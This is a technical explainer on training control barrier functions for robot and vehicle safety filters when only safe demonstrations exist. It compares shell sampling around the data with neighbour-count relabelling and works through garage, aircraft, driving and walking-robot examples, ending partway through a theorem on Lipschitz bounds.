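# Generating unsafe examples for barrier functions when only safe demonstrations are available

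## Why safe examples alone cannot define a safe set

A barrier function assigns a number to every state of a machine, positive if the state is safe and negative if it is not. Control engineers use barrier functions to build safety filters, programs that correct any harmful action a controller chooses before it reaches the motors. An engineer can write the function by hand for a simple machine, but researchers increasingly fit it to data for complicated ones. Like training a classifier, this requires examples of both classes, here safe and unsafe states.

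Often only safe examples are available. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu et al., 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designers have recordings of a human driver. Each recording, or demonstration, is a sequence of states and actions. The state is a list of numbers describing the situation at one instant (position, speed, heading, gap to the car in front), and the action is what the driver does with the pedals and the wheel. A thousand hours of careful driving contain no collisions, and probably no moments at which it was already too late to brake.

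Unsafe examples are expensive to collect on real robots. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, point out that a robot's unsafe interactions include falls and collisions, which lead to repairs. They also found that earlier methods that learn the limits by comparing safe runs with unsafe ones went through at least 80 unsafe runs on an inverted pendulum, one of the simplest control problems. Those failures do no damage in simulation, but crashing 80 cars to build a training set would be impractical.

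Crashes are easy to simulate, but someone still has to program what counts as a crash. Sometimes this is simple. In one experiment by Robey and colleagues, two aircraft had to stay a fixed minimum distance apart, so a single inequality defined safety, and unsafe samples could be drawn from states that violated it or came close. A robot that works from camera images has no such inequality. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) studies this case, where "safe" means only that the person who supplied the demonstrations judged them safe. Many methods cannot handle this case. According to *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026), even previous work that learned from demonstrations without safety labels relied on an unsafe set specified in advance.

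### The barrier function and the filter

The failure set is the set of states that the machine must never reach. Everything outside it is the geometric safe set, $S$. Being in $S$ now does not guarantee that the machine can avoid failure later. A car doing 20 m/s ten metres from a wall has not hit anything, but it needs 25 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s². A more useful set is a control-invariant set, which *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024) defines as a set where, from any state in it, some choice of actions over time keeps the system in the set forever.

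Suppose the state $x$ changes according to $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $f$ is the drift of the system, $u$ is the action and $g$ describes the action's effect. A candidate barrier function $h$ marks out a set

$$C = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}.$$

When $h$ comes from data, $C$ is the learned safe set. In the standard definition, by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, $h$ must be continuously differentiable and must meet a derivative condition at every state:

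$$\sup_{u \in U}\; \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The left side is the best rate of change of $h$ that any available action can achieve. On the right, $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$, very often just a positive multiple of $h$. (Some authors flip the sign of $h$. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, have it negative on the safe side.)

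In the 1940s Nagumo proved that a system stays in such a set if $h$ never decreases at the boundary. Some later versions required that $h$ never decrease anywhere, which is stricter than safety requires because the system could then never move closer to the boundary. The right-hand side of the modern condition allows $h$ to decrease, but ever more slowly as it nears zero. Ames and colleagues show that any suitably smooth controller whose actions satisfy the inequality keeps the system in $C$, provided that the gradient of $h$ does not vanish on the boundary.

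The safety filter applies the condition to somebody else's controller. Let $u_{\text{ref}}$ be the action proposed by a reference controller, one that pursues the task without regard to safety. The filter outputs

$$u^*(x) = \arg\min_{u\in U} \|u - u_{\text{ref}}(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

This is the nearest action that satisfies the constraint. The constraint is linear in $u$, so with simple limits on the controls, a computer can solve the problem about a thousand times a second, according to Castañeda and colleagues.

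Suppose a car drives slowly towards a garage wall. The state is the distance $x$ to the wall in metres, the action is the forward speed $u$ in metres per second, and any distance under 2 metres counts as failure. Let $h(x) = x - 2$ and $\alpha(r) = r$. Forward motion shrinks the distance, so $\dot h = -u$, and the condition becomes $u \le x - 2$. If the reference controller proposes 4 m/s at 5 metres, the filter cuts it to 3 m/s. The filter would leave a proposal of 2 m/s unchanged. The limit falls to 1 m/s at 3 metres and zero at 2 metres. A car that starts at 5 metres and always drives at the limit has $h = 3e^{-t}$ after $t$ seconds, so it approaches the 2-metre line without crossing it.

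### The training loss without its unsafe term

In the garage the wall's position gave $h$ at once. When $h$ has to come from data, Robey and colleagues train it by minimising a sum of three penalties, and Castañeda and colleagues use the same form. With $[z]_+$ for the larger of $z$ and zero, the loss is

$$\lambda_s \sum_{\text{safe } x_i} [\gamma_{\text{safe}} - h(x_i)]_+ \;+\; \lambda_u \sum_{\text{unsafe } x_j} [h(x_j) + \gamma_{\text{unsafe}}]_+ \;+\; \lambda_d \sum_{(x_i,u_i)} \big[\gamma_{\text{dyn}} - \nabla h(x_i)\cdot(f(x_i)+g(x_i)u_i) - \alpha(h(x_i))\big]_+ .$$

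Each bracket is a hinge loss, which is zero when its inequality holds and grows with the size of the violation. The first sum pushes $h$ above a margin $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ on safe states. The second pushes it below $-\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$ on unsafe states. The third enforces the derivative condition, with a small margin, at the recorded states and actions. Using the recorded actions is valid because the condition requires only one action that works at each state, and the demonstrator's action is a candidate. The $\lambda$s are weights.

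Without unsafe examples, the second sum is empty, and a constant function $h(x) = c$ with $c > 0$ can minimize the other two. Its gradient is zero everywhere, so its rate of change is zero whatever the machine does. With $\alpha(r) = r$, the derivative condition becomes $0 \ge -c$, which holds for any positive $c$. If $c$ is also at least as large as both margins, $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{dyn}}$, both remaining sums are exactly zero. Robey and colleagues' two-dimensional test problem uses $\alpha(r) = r$, a safe margin of 0.1 and a derivative margin of 0.01, so $h = 0.1$ everywhere fits perfectly.

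It is also useless, because the learned safe set is the whole state space, including the walls. Every action satisfies the filter's constraint, so the filter leaves the reference controller's actions unchanged, and the car in the garage drives into the wall at 4 m/s.

A positive constant function meets the definition of a barrier function. The theorem about staying in $C$ also holds, because $C$ is then the whole state space, which no system can leave. The requirement on the gradient at the boundary holds trivially because there is no boundary. The penalty on parameter size that Robey and colleagues add to the loss does little to prevent this solution. A neural network with all its weights at zero and an output offset of 0.1 has a penalty of only 0.01, and if anything the penalty favours flat functions.

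Testing on held-out data does not reveal the problem either, because the held-out demonstrations are also safe and the constant function scores perfectly on them. Ten times as many safe demonstrations would not change this. In practice, training would seldom produce an exact constant. It would produce a function that is positive on the data but whose values elsewhere depend on the network's architecture and random initialization, and the loss would not show where those values are wrong.

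A single unsafe example rules out a constant function, since no number is both at least 0.1 and at most −0.3 (the unsafe margin in the same test problem). But it still allows a function that is negative near that state and positive everywhere else. Generated unsafe examples therefore have to be in the right places, and close enough together, to determine the boundary.

### Learning from positive examples

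Learning theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s. In *Language Identification in the Limit*, Gold (1967) considered a learner that must work out which language, from a known class, it is being shown. An "informant" labels strings as inside or outside the language, while a "text" lists only strings inside it, eventually including every one. Gold found that an informant is enough to learn the context-sensitive languages, but a text is not enough to learn even the regular languages, a much simpler class.

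More data would not help, because the text already includes every string in the language. Suppose the class contains every finite set of strings and one infinite set. If the learner guesses the infinite set and the truth is a finite part of it, no string will contradict the guess. If it guesses only the strings it has seen, it gets the finite sets right but revises forever on the infinite one. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) restates Gold's theorem that no algorithm succeeds on such a class. Angluin later found the condition under which a class can be learned. Roughly, each language must have a finite sample that no smaller language inside it, among those in the class, also contains.

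A constant barrier function overestimates the safe set in the same way as a classifier that labels everything positive. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) describe this classifier in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*. It agrees with every positive sample but is wrong about every point outside the target set.

Safe examples alone can be enough if the learner may choose only from a restricted family of sets. Natarajan began work on this problem in 1987. In *Some Results on Learning* (Natarajan, 1989), the learner gets only positive examples, and its answer must lie entirely inside the true set while missing little of it. Natarajan proved that this is possible exactly when the family is not too large and is closed under intersection, meaning that the overlap of any two of its sets, unless empty, also belongs to the family. The learner then outputs the smallest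 set in the family that contains the data.

Closure under intersection is necessary. Suppose the family contains two sets $A$ and $B$ but not their overlap, and the learner sees only points from the overlap. The true set could be either one, so an answer guaranteed to lie inside it must lie inside both. If the answer must also contain every point in the overlap, it must equal the overlap, which the learner cannot output because it is not in the family.

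Suppose a designer assumes that the safe combinations of speed and following distance form a rectangle. Rectangles are closed under intersection, so there is a smallest one that contains all the recorded states. If the recordings show speeds from 0 to 25 m/s and gaps from 10 to 80 metres, the smallest rectangle has those sides. But it includes the corner at 25 m/s with a 10-metre gap, where no careful driver ever went. Natarajan's guarantee holds only if the true safe set belongs to the assumed family, and here it does not. A richer family does not obviously help. If the family contains every possible set, the smallest one that fits is just the set of recorded states. The families used for barrier functions in practice, such as neural networks of a fixed size, generally have no smallest member that fits the data.

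Natarajan conjectured that closure would remain necessary even for a learner allowed a few false positives. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) disproved this in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*. In their counterexample, the learner adds a randomly chosen extra point to its answer, so it rarely includes any particular wrong point. This is enough when success is measured by average error over a fixed distribution. It is much less reassuring for a safety filter, because a reference controller that ignores safety may steer straight for the states included by mistake. Natarajan's stricter version of the problem, which allows no false positives, therefore seems more relevant to safety filters.

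An assumption about the data distribution can also make it possible to learn from positive examples alone. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) extends the impossibility results to cases where positive examples make up a guaranteed share of the distribution. But Ben-David and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work that a mild smoothness condition on the distribution is enough to make many more families learnable.

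### The two errors and what they cost

A learned safe set can leave out a safe state, which is a false unsafe, or include an unsafe state, which is a missed unsafe. In learning theory, these errors are called false negatives and false positives, respectively, because "positive" here means safe. The terms are reversed for alarms, where "positive" means danger.

In the garage, a learned function $h(x) = x - 4$ wrongly marks every distance between 2 and 4 metres as unsafe. The car slows too early and stops 4 metres from the wall, so if the parking space requires it to come within 3 metres, it never parks. Luo and Ma faced a similar problem with a robot that gathers its own data inside the region certified so far. If the region is too small, the robot cannot explore, so they added a term to their training that favours larger regions. One of their tasks is to swing a rod as far as possible while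 keeping it under 90 degrees, so the best performance is just below the limit.

With $h(x) = x - 1$, the filter is too permissive instead. At 2 metres it still allows 1 m/s towards the wall, and the car enters the failure set. This is usually the worse error, because people notice a needlessly cautious filter in daily use but may not notice a permissive one until an accident. Still, a filter designed only to avoid classifying unsafe states as safe becomes so cautious that people switch it off.

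A constant function that labels every state safe never rejects a safe state, but it misses every unsafe one. If only the recorded states are labeled safe, no unsafe state is missed, but every unrecorded safe state is rejected. Both labelings fit the safe demonstrations equally well, so choosing a boundary between these extremes requires an assumption.

Robey and colleagues label a thin shell around the demonstrations as unsafe, assuming that the demonstrations cover the states worth keeping and that losing the states just beyond them is acceptable. Castañeda and colleagues simulate actions that the demonstrator would probably not take, and assume that one step of such an action leads to an unsafe state. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) compares the demonstrations with the behaviour of a reference controller, which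 helps only if the demonstrator avoided the controller's routes because they were dangerous. One-class methods draw a boundary directly around the safe examples, and assume in advance either its shape or how sparse the data must become before a state counts as unsafe.

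## Labelling states at the edge of the demonstrations as unsafe

The shell that Robey and colleagues label as unsafe follows the shape of the recorded data. They need only the demonstrations and two distances to place it.

### Building the shell

Draw a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around every recorded state $x_i$, containing all the states within that distance. The interior of the union of these balls is the demonstrated region:

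$$D = \operatorname{int}\bigcup_i \{x : \|x - x_i\| \le \epsilon\}.$$

The shell $N$ is a layer of width $\sigma$ around it:

$$N = \{x \notin D : x \text{ lies within } \sigma \text{ of the boundary of } D\}.$$

A state belongs to the shell if its nearest recorded state is between $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon + \sigma$ away. Robey and colleagues pick points from the shell, either on a grid or at random, and use them as the unsafe examples in the training loss.

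In the garage example, with its 2-metre limit, suppose the recordings contain distances from 3 to 8 metres at 0.5-metre intervals. With $\epsilon = 0.3$ the balls overlap, and $D$ runs from 2.7 to 8.3 metres. With $\sigma = 0.2$ the shell consists of two strips, one from 2.5 to 2.7 metres and one from 8.3 to 8.5. If training succeeds, $h$ crosses zero somewhere between 2.7 and 3 metres, depending on the margins and on how steep $h$ can be. The filter therefore keeps the car out of at least 0.7 metres of usable floor. The state 8.4 metres from the wall is also labelled unsafe because no recording included it, even though the car is in no danger there.

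The shell points have no recorded actions because the demonstrator never went there. The method does not need actions at these points, since the unsafe term of the loss uses only the value of $h$. Actions enter through the derivative condition, which the method enforces at the demonstrated states. A machine that starts inside the learned safe set and obeys a valid filter never reaches the shell, so the best action there does not matter.

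Beyond the shell there are no labels at all, and $h$ can take any value. It could be large and positive one metre from the wall. Robey and colleagues deal with this by counting only nearby states as part of the learned safe set:

$$C = \{x \in D \cup N : h(x) \ge 0\}.$$

Making $h$ negative throughout the shell is enough for a machine that moves continuously, because the machine cannot get past the shell without crossing it. A filter that runs a thousand times a second checks a car moving at 3 m/s every 3 millimetres, so the car will not skip a 20-centimetre strip between checks.

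The protection is weaker if the machine starts outside the shell or if its state estimate jumps. Suppose a camera error moves the estimated distance from 2.9 to 2.2 metres. The estimate is now beyond the shell, where $h$ may well be positive, so the filter may let the car drive on. In a two-dimensional test by Robey and colleagues, runs that began well outside $D$ returned to the learned set, but the construction does not guarantee this.

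The choice of $\epsilon$ matters much more than the choice of $\sigma$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, 10-centimetre gaps separate neighbouring balls in the garage. These gaps become part of the shell, and the learned safe set splits into eleven disconnected pieces. The filter would then keep the car in whichever piece it started in. With $\epsilon = 1.2$, $D$ extends to 1.8 metres from the wall. The last 20 centimetres are in the failure set, but no unsafe label covers them.

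Robey and colleagues require $D$ to lie inside the geometric safe set $S$. They say this is easy to arrange by reducing $\epsilon$ or leaving out recorded states close to the limit, which is true if the limit is known. If the demonstrations are the only evidence, they can't show that $\epsilon$ is too large, and whoever chooses it has to guess how close to danger the demonstrator was willing to go.

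Changing the shell's width $\sigma$ hardly moves the boundary, because the shell still begins at distance $\epsilon$ from the data. A wider shell is harder to jump across, but it takes more points to fill.

### Regions that need no unsafe labels

Suppose a cleaning robot circles an empty room, always a metre from the walls. The recorded positions form a ring, so the shell has an outer layer facing the walls and an inner layer facing the middle of the room. The inner layer labels safe floor as unsafe. Robey and colleagues call it counter-intuitive to require these labels and give a condition for dropping the requirement.

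Let $F$ be a set of states that are outside the learned safe set but inside $S$. The designer can leave out the unsafe labels in $F$ if every continuous path from $F$ to the outside of $S$ must first pass through the learned safe set. For example, a robot in the middle of the room cannot reach a wall without entering the ring, where the filter controls it.

The condition does not require the data to surround $F$. In the garage, a car more than 8.3 metres away has to drive through the learned safe set before it can hit the wall. The strip from 8.3 to 8.5 metres therefore also qualifies, and dropping its labels removes the odd result at the far end.

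The first of two catches is that $F$ has to be safe, and safe demonstrations cannot establish that. The recordings would form the same ring whether the middle of the room contained a pillar or was empty. If there were a pillar, a designer who removed the inner labels based only on the recordings would remove the ones that prevent collisions with it.

The second is that the path has to pass through the learned safe set in the full state space, not only in position. Suppose the state includes speed, and the robot only ever circled slowly in the demonstrations. A robot that drives out fast from the centre then crosses the ring without its state ever entering the learned safe set, because nobody demonstrated that speed there. By the time it reaches the ring, it may be too late to stop.

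### The two-aircraft test

Robey and colleagues tried the exemption on two simulated aircraft flying in two dimensions. The state has six numbers, two position coordinates and a heading for each aircraft. The controller sets each aircraft's speed and turning rate, and the speed cannot fall below 0.1, so neither aircraft can stop. The aircraft must stay at least 0.5 units apart.

The demonstrations came from two sources. One was an automatic controller that plans ahead, combined with a collision-avoidance barrier function that other researchers had derived by hand. This controller flew the aircraft from 400 random starting conditions. The other source was human players, who steered both aircraft in a web-based simulator with no automatic help. Robey and colleagues trained a neural network on each dataset, using two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

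The aircraft then started on opposite sides of a circle of radius 1, facing each other, so that the planning controller alone would have made them collide. From every starting position tried, both learned functions steered the aircraft apart. The learned functions were somewhat more cautious than the hand-derived one, which let the aircraft pass closer together.

This is a good result for the training method but weak evidence for edge labelling, because the unsafe examples did not come from the edge of the data. Robey and colleagues used the known minimum distance to sample states in which the aircraft were at most 0.55 units apart, 1.1 times that minimum. They also added safe examples by hand, from states in which the aircraft were 1.5 to 2.5 units apart. The exemption justifies these examples, since aircraft that far apart have to come closer before they can collide. The test runs began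 2 units apart, in the middle of that range.

A shell around the 400 flights would instead have put unsafe labels on every side of the data, including on many harmless combinations of position and heading that no flight included. The human recordings removed the dependence on a hand-derived barrier function, but the unsafe examples used with them still came from the collision distance. The test therefore cannot show how well the method works when nobody can specify that distance.

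### Taking the unsafe examples from the recordings

Covering the shell also takes many more points as the state gains coordinates. Robey and colleagues estimate that covering a region takes on the order of $(r/\bar\epsilon)^d$ points, where $r$ is the region's diameter, $\bar\epsilon$ the spacing of the points and $d$ the number of coordinates. With 20 grid values per coordinate, a two-dimensional box takes 400 points, a four-dimensional one takes 160,000, and the six-dimensional state of the two aircraft would take 64 million.

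Even a thin shell contains many grid points in high dimensions, because much of a region's volume is near its surface. The outermost layer of the grid holds 76 of the 400 points in two dimensions and about 30 million of the 64 million in six. Random sampling has the same problem if it must leave no gaps. Robey and colleagues point out that demonstrations usually occupy a small part of the state space. This reduces $r$ but does not change the exponent.

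One way around this is to relabel some of the recorded states as unsafe instead of sampling the shell. *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (Lindemann, Hu and colleagues, 2020) does this for a simulated two-legged robot walking down a slope. The algorithm counts how many recorded states lie within a fixed distance of each recorded state, and marks those with low counts as boundary points. A state at the edge of the data should have a low count because it has neighbours on only one side.

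They checked the algorithm on simple shapes, including a regular grid of 8,000 points in a unit cube, with a radius of 0.13 and a threshold of 70. Counting the point itself, a point deep inside this cube has 81 points within the radius and a point in the middle of a face has 51, so the threshold separates them. On 1,000 randomly scattered points, the algorithm marked most of those on the two faces they examined.

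A fixed distance works poorly if some parts of the data are denser than others. Every state in a thinly recorded region has few neighbours, and the algorithm marks the whole region as boundary. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, replaced the fixed distance with a count of reverse nearest neighbours. The procedure has four steps:

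1. Compute the distance between every pair of recorded states.
2. For each state, list its $k$ nearest neighbours.
3. For each state, count how many of the other states' lists it appears in.
4. If the count is at or below a threshold $\eta$, move the state from the safe examples to the unsafe ones.

Each state has a list of its $k$ nearest neighbours, so the average number of lists a state appears on is exactly $k$. States in the interior tend to appear on more lists because they have neighbours on all sides. A state at the edge appears on fewer because its few neighbours usually have closer neighbours further in.

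Suppose the garage recordings contain seven distances, from 3 to 9 metres in steps of one metre, and $k = 2$.

| Distance to wall (m) | Its two nearest neighbours | Lists it appears in | Label if $\eta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4, 5 | 1 | unsafe |
| 4 | 3, 5 | 2 | safe |
| 5 | 4, 6 | 3 | safe |
| 6 | 5, 7 | 2 | safe |
| 7 | 6, 8 | 3 | safe |
| 8 | 7, 9 | 2 | safe |
| 9 | 7, 8 | 1 | unsafe |

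With a threshold of 1, the algorithm finds the two end states. But if the threshold is raised to 2, it labels five of the seven states unsafe, including the middle one, and only the states at 5 and 7 metres remain safe.

A larger $k$ makes the counts less erratic. With $k = 4$ they are 2, 3, 6, 6, 6, 3 and 2. A threshold of 2 then removes one state at each end, a threshold of 3 removes two at each end, and neither removes the middle three. So $k$ determines how far in from the edge the counts are lowered, and $\eta$ determines how many of those low-count states are removed.

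Suppose the seven distances are 3, 3.5, 4, 6, 8, 8.5 and 9 metres, with $k = 2$ again. The states at 3, 3.5 and 4 metres are one another's nearest neighbours, and so are those at 8, 8.5 and 9. The state at 6 metres has 4 and 8 as its nearest neighbours, but it is not among theirs, so its count is zero. Both end states have a count of 2. With a threshold of 1, the algorithm marks the state at 6 metres, in the middle of the garage, as unsafe and leaves both ends safe. The learned safe set then has a hole around 6 metres, and no unsafe label prevents $h$ from staying positive all the way to the wall.

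Counting reverse neighbours handles one kind of uneven data better than using a fixed distance. If a large region is thinly but evenly recorded, its interior states are among one another's nearest neighbours and get normal counts. Where the density changes, however, states in the thin part can get counts that are too low, because their nearest neighbours include states in the dense part, which have closer neighbours of their own.

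### What relabelling does to the training problem

The states this algorithm labels unsafe are ones the demonstrator visited without harm, so they are definitely outside the failure set, whereas a shell point might be safe or unsafe. The method deliberately treats some states as unsafe despite evidence that they are safe, in order to get negative examples without having to construct the shell.

Relabelling also creates a conflict that the shell avoids. In the 2021 method, a relabelled state is removed from the safe examples, but its recorded action stays in the derivative term of the loss. In their experiments, Lindemann and colleagues used $\alpha(r) = r$, an unsafe margin of 0.05 and a derivative margin of 0.01. At a state where $h$ is −0.05, the condition therefore requires $h$ to rise at a rate of at least 0.06 under the recorded action, before any allowance for errors in the model. This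 is possible if the demonstrator was returning towards the middle of the data. If the demonstrator was still drifting outwards, the label and the derivative condition conflict, and training has to trade one off against the other. This conflict is one reason to follow the advice, given by both groups of researchers, that demonstrations should show how to move away from the unsafe set.

Thin data cause a more basic problem. A single recorded run is a curve through the state space, and each state along it has neighbours ahead and behind, so the algorithm relabels only the two ends as unsafe. It adds no unsafe labels to the sides of the curve because no states were recorded there. Suppose the state in the garage example also included speed, and every recording followed the same speed profile. The relabelled points would mark the nearest and farthest distances, but none would mark any speed as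 too high.

Lindemann and colleagues recognise that the unsafe points have to surround the demonstrated region, and suggest sampling extra points near the relabelled ones to close the gaps. That brings back some of the sampling that relabelling was supposed to avoid. The extra points also do not obviously help with a single curve, since they would cluster around its ends.

In the original construction, the designer chooses the distances $\epsilon$ and $\sigma$ and derives the unsafe points from them. Here the designer starts with the unsafe points and then works out how large a region they cover. Lindemann and colleagues suggest measuring the distance from each data point to the nearest relabelled one and taking the maximum or the average. The average will be too small for some parts of the boundary, so it seems risky if the aim is a complete enclosure.

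### The driving test

The main test of relabelling was keeping a car in its lane in CARLA, a driving simulator. The state consisted of the car's speed, an internal term of the speed controller, the car's sideways distance from the lane's reference path, and its heading error. A built-in controller handled the speed, and the learned function handled the steering. The demonstrations were recordings of another automatic controller, which had access to the exact state, driving through a left turn on a training course.

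Lindemann and colleagues set $k = 200$ and chose $\eta$ so that the algorithm relabelled 40 percent of the safe states as unsafe. They trained a small network, with layers of 32 and 16 neurons, on the relabelled data. At each moment the car applied the smallest steering input that satisfied the barrier condition. The car had no separate lane-following controller, so any lane keeping came from the learned function.

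On the training course and a second course that had supplied no data, they started the car from a range of sideways and heading errors and compared its largest sideways error with the demonstrator's. One run on the second course ended in a collision, which they don't explain. They also trained a version that estimated the sideways distance from dashboard camera images, and it fell further behind the demonstrator, which still had exact measurements.

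The car experiment is a fairer test of edge labelling than the aircraft experiment, because its unsafe labels came from the recordings rather than from a formula for the edge of the road. But it does not isolate the effect of the labels, because it includes no other values of $k$ or other relabelled fractions, and the collision could equally well be due to the model of the car or to the new course.

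In four dimensions, discarding 40 percent of the data can remove only a thin layer at the edge. If the data filled a four-dimensional box evenly and the algorithm found the edge perfectly, removing the outer 40 percent of the volume would leave a box with 88 percent of the original width, a loss of 6 percent at each side. In one dimension, removing the same fraction would take 20 percent off each end.

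However, because the algorithm always relabels 40 percent of the states, recording more runs over the same territory does not bring the learned boundary closer to the edge of the data.

The driving data are also unlikely to fill a box evenly. A simulator that records states at regular intervals produces few points where the state changes quickly and many where it settles. In the model that Lindemann and colleagues fitted to the car, the speed settles at about 5.6 m/s and the speed controller's internal term at about −17. A car starting from rest passes through the low speeds quickly, so the data contain few points from the start-up phase.

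Mixed units make this worse, because the shell and the neighbour counts both depend on distances between states, which combine metres, radians and metres per second. The internal term moves through a range of about 17, while the sideways error of a car in its lane is perhaps a metre and the heading error a fraction of a radian. If the algorithm computes distances from these raw numbers, the states it marks as the edge may belong to the start-up phase and have little to do with the side of the lane. Rescaling each coordinate would help, but the choice of scale adds another assumption about where the boundary lies.

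The same sparsity affects rare manoeuvres. A careful driver rarely brakes hard, so the recordings contain few states with hard braking, and a neighbour count is likely to count them as edge states. These are some of the most informative states in the data, because they show how to recover from dangerous situations.

Finally, the time and memory needed for relabelling grow with the square of the number of recorded states. In 2020 Lindemann and colleagues ran their fixed-distance version on 100,000 states of the walking robot. A full table of the distances between those states has 10 billion entries, or about 40 gigabytes at four bytes each, and ten times as many states would need a hundred times the space. Some search methods avoid the full table, but they lose much of their advantage as the number of coordinates grows. Relabelling therefore replaces computation that is exponential in the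 dimension with computation that is quadratic in the data, but covering a high-dimensional region densely still takes exponentially many recorded states.

### Systems that jump

The walking robot is a hybrid system: its state changes smoothly while a leg swings and jumps when the foot lands. For such systems, Lindemann and colleagues draw one set of balls around the states recorded during smooth motion and another around the states recorded at jumps, each set with its own radius, and put a single shell around both. The derivative condition doesn't apply at a jump, so they instead require that some action makes $h$ zero or positive immediately afterwards.

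The argument for ignoring states beyond the shell is weaker when the system can jump, because a jump can land beyond the shell without passing through it. The jump condition uses the value of $h$ at the landing point, but $h$ is arbitrary beyond the shell, so a positive value there doesn't show that the state is safe. A cautious designer would also check that the landing point lies in $D \cup N$.

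One of the two tests was a bouncing ball that had to keep its speed at or below 2. The data were 5,000 safe states on an even grid near the known speed limit and 4,560 unsafe states on a grid along the edge of the shell. The learned function kept the ball within the limit during flight and bounce, and was slightly more cautious than one derived by hand. As with the aircraft, however, the labels were in the right place because somebody knew the limit and collected data right up to it.

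The walking robot is a better test of relabelling, since no simple formula identifies the states from which it will fall. Lindemann and colleagues recorded 500 runs of an existing controller and found the boundary with the fixed-distance count. They then used the learned function to correct a controller that did nothing, and counted a run as a success if the robot took at least eight steps. The set of successful starting positions was similar to the existing controller's and included some from which the existing controller fell.

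That last result shows that walking was possible beyond the boundary of the demonstrations. The learned safe set was smaller than the region in which the demonstrator succeeded, as edge labelling should make it, but the robot also walked from some states outside that set.

*Learning Robust Hybrid Control Barrier Functions for Uncertain Systems* (Robey, Lindemann and colleagues, 2021) kept the same regions and shell but allowed for errors in the model of the robot by tightening the derivative condition by an amount proportional to the possible error. In simulations with random disturbances, the robot took more steps on average with this version than with the earlier learned function, which outperformed the demonstrator. The improvement came from the derivative condition, and the rule for generating unsafe examples did not change.

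### Later variants

More recent work still avoids unfamiliar states but does not necessarily identify them by geometry. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) trains a filter on previously collected data to steer away from both unsafe states and out-of-distribution ones, meaning states unlike those in the data, because the filter itself would be unreliable there. This seems a better justification for the shell than the claim that its states are dangerous. If all the recordings stop 8 metres from the garage wall, they don't show whether a car at 8.4 metres is in a bad position, but the filter certainly had no training data from that distance.

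Other methods label states without using the edge of the demonstrations. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* first infers a constraint from the demonstrations and then uses it to label states in newly simulated runs, so it can label states as unsafe even when they are far from the recorded data.

*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* points out that earlier methods for learning barriers from demonstrations need recorded actions and train only on a fixed dataset. Edge labelling has both limitations. The shell points need no actions, but the derivative term needs them at the demonstrated states. A video of a careful driver would be enough to draw the shell, if someone could extract the states from it, but it would not supply the recorded actions for the derivative term.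 The 2026 method therefore learns its barrier while a simulated agent practises imitating the demonstrator, and needs neither recorded actions nor safety labels.

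## How margins, smoothness and sample spacing set the boundary

Training controls the value of $h$ only at a finite number of points, but the shell stops a machine only if $h$ is negative throughout it, including between those points. Robey and colleagues rule out positive values there by limiting how steep $h$ can be. This limit also determines how close the learned boundary can lie to the edge of the data.

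### From sampled points to whole regions

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function can change per unit of distance. If $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L_h$, its values at two states $x$ and $y$ differ by at most $L_h\|x-y\|$. A covering net of a region is a finite set of sample points such that every point in the region is within a stated distance of at least one of them. For the shell $N$, this distance is $\bar\epsilon$.

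Suppose training has pushed $h$ to $-\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$ or lower at every point of a covering net of the shell. Any state $x$ in the shell has a sample point $x_j$ within $\bar\epsilon$, so

$$h(x) \;\le\; h(x_j) + L_h\|x-x_j\| \;\le\; -\gamma_{\text{unsafe}} + L_h\bar\epsilon .$$

The right side is negative if $L_h < \gamma_{\text{unsafe}}/\bar\epsilon$. Under that limit, $h$ cannot rise to zero between sample points, so it is negative on the whole shell.

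The argument for the safe side is the same with the signs reversed. The demonstrated states form a covering net of the demonstrated region $D$ with distance $\epsilon$, because $D$ consists of the balls of that radius around them. If $h(x_i) \ge \gamma_{\text{safe}}$ and $L_h \le \gamma_{\text{safe}}/\epsilon$, then everywhere in the ball around $x_i$

$$h(x) \;\ge\; \gamma_{\text{safe}} - L_h\epsilon \;\ge\; 0 .$$

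For the derivative condition, fix the recorded action $u_i$ and define

$$q_i(x) = \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u_i\big) + \alpha(h(x)).$$

The condition holds at $x$ if $q_i(x) \ge 0$ for at least one recorded action. Training pushes $q_i(x_i)$ to at least $\gamma_{\text{dyn}}$. If $q_i$ has a Lipschitz constant $L_q \le \gamma_{\text{dyn}}/\epsilon$, it stays at or above zero at every state within $\epsilon$ of $x_i$, so the action that worked at $x_i$ also works at those states.

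$L_q$ is harder to keep small than $L_h$, because $q_i$ contains the gradient of $h$. By the product rule,

$$L_q \;\le\; M L_{\nabla h} + L_h L_F + L_\alpha L_h ,$$

where $M$ is the highest speed at which the state moves under $u_i$, $L_F$ is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics under that action, $L_\alpha$ is that of $\alpha$, and $L_{\nabla h}$ limits how fast the gradient of $h$ changes. The function therefore has to be gently curved as well as not too steep.

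Each limit applies only inside the ball around one sample, so $h$ can be steep in one place and flat in another. If all three conditions hold, the theorem of Robey and colleagues states that

$$\bar D \subseteq C \subset D \subseteq S$$

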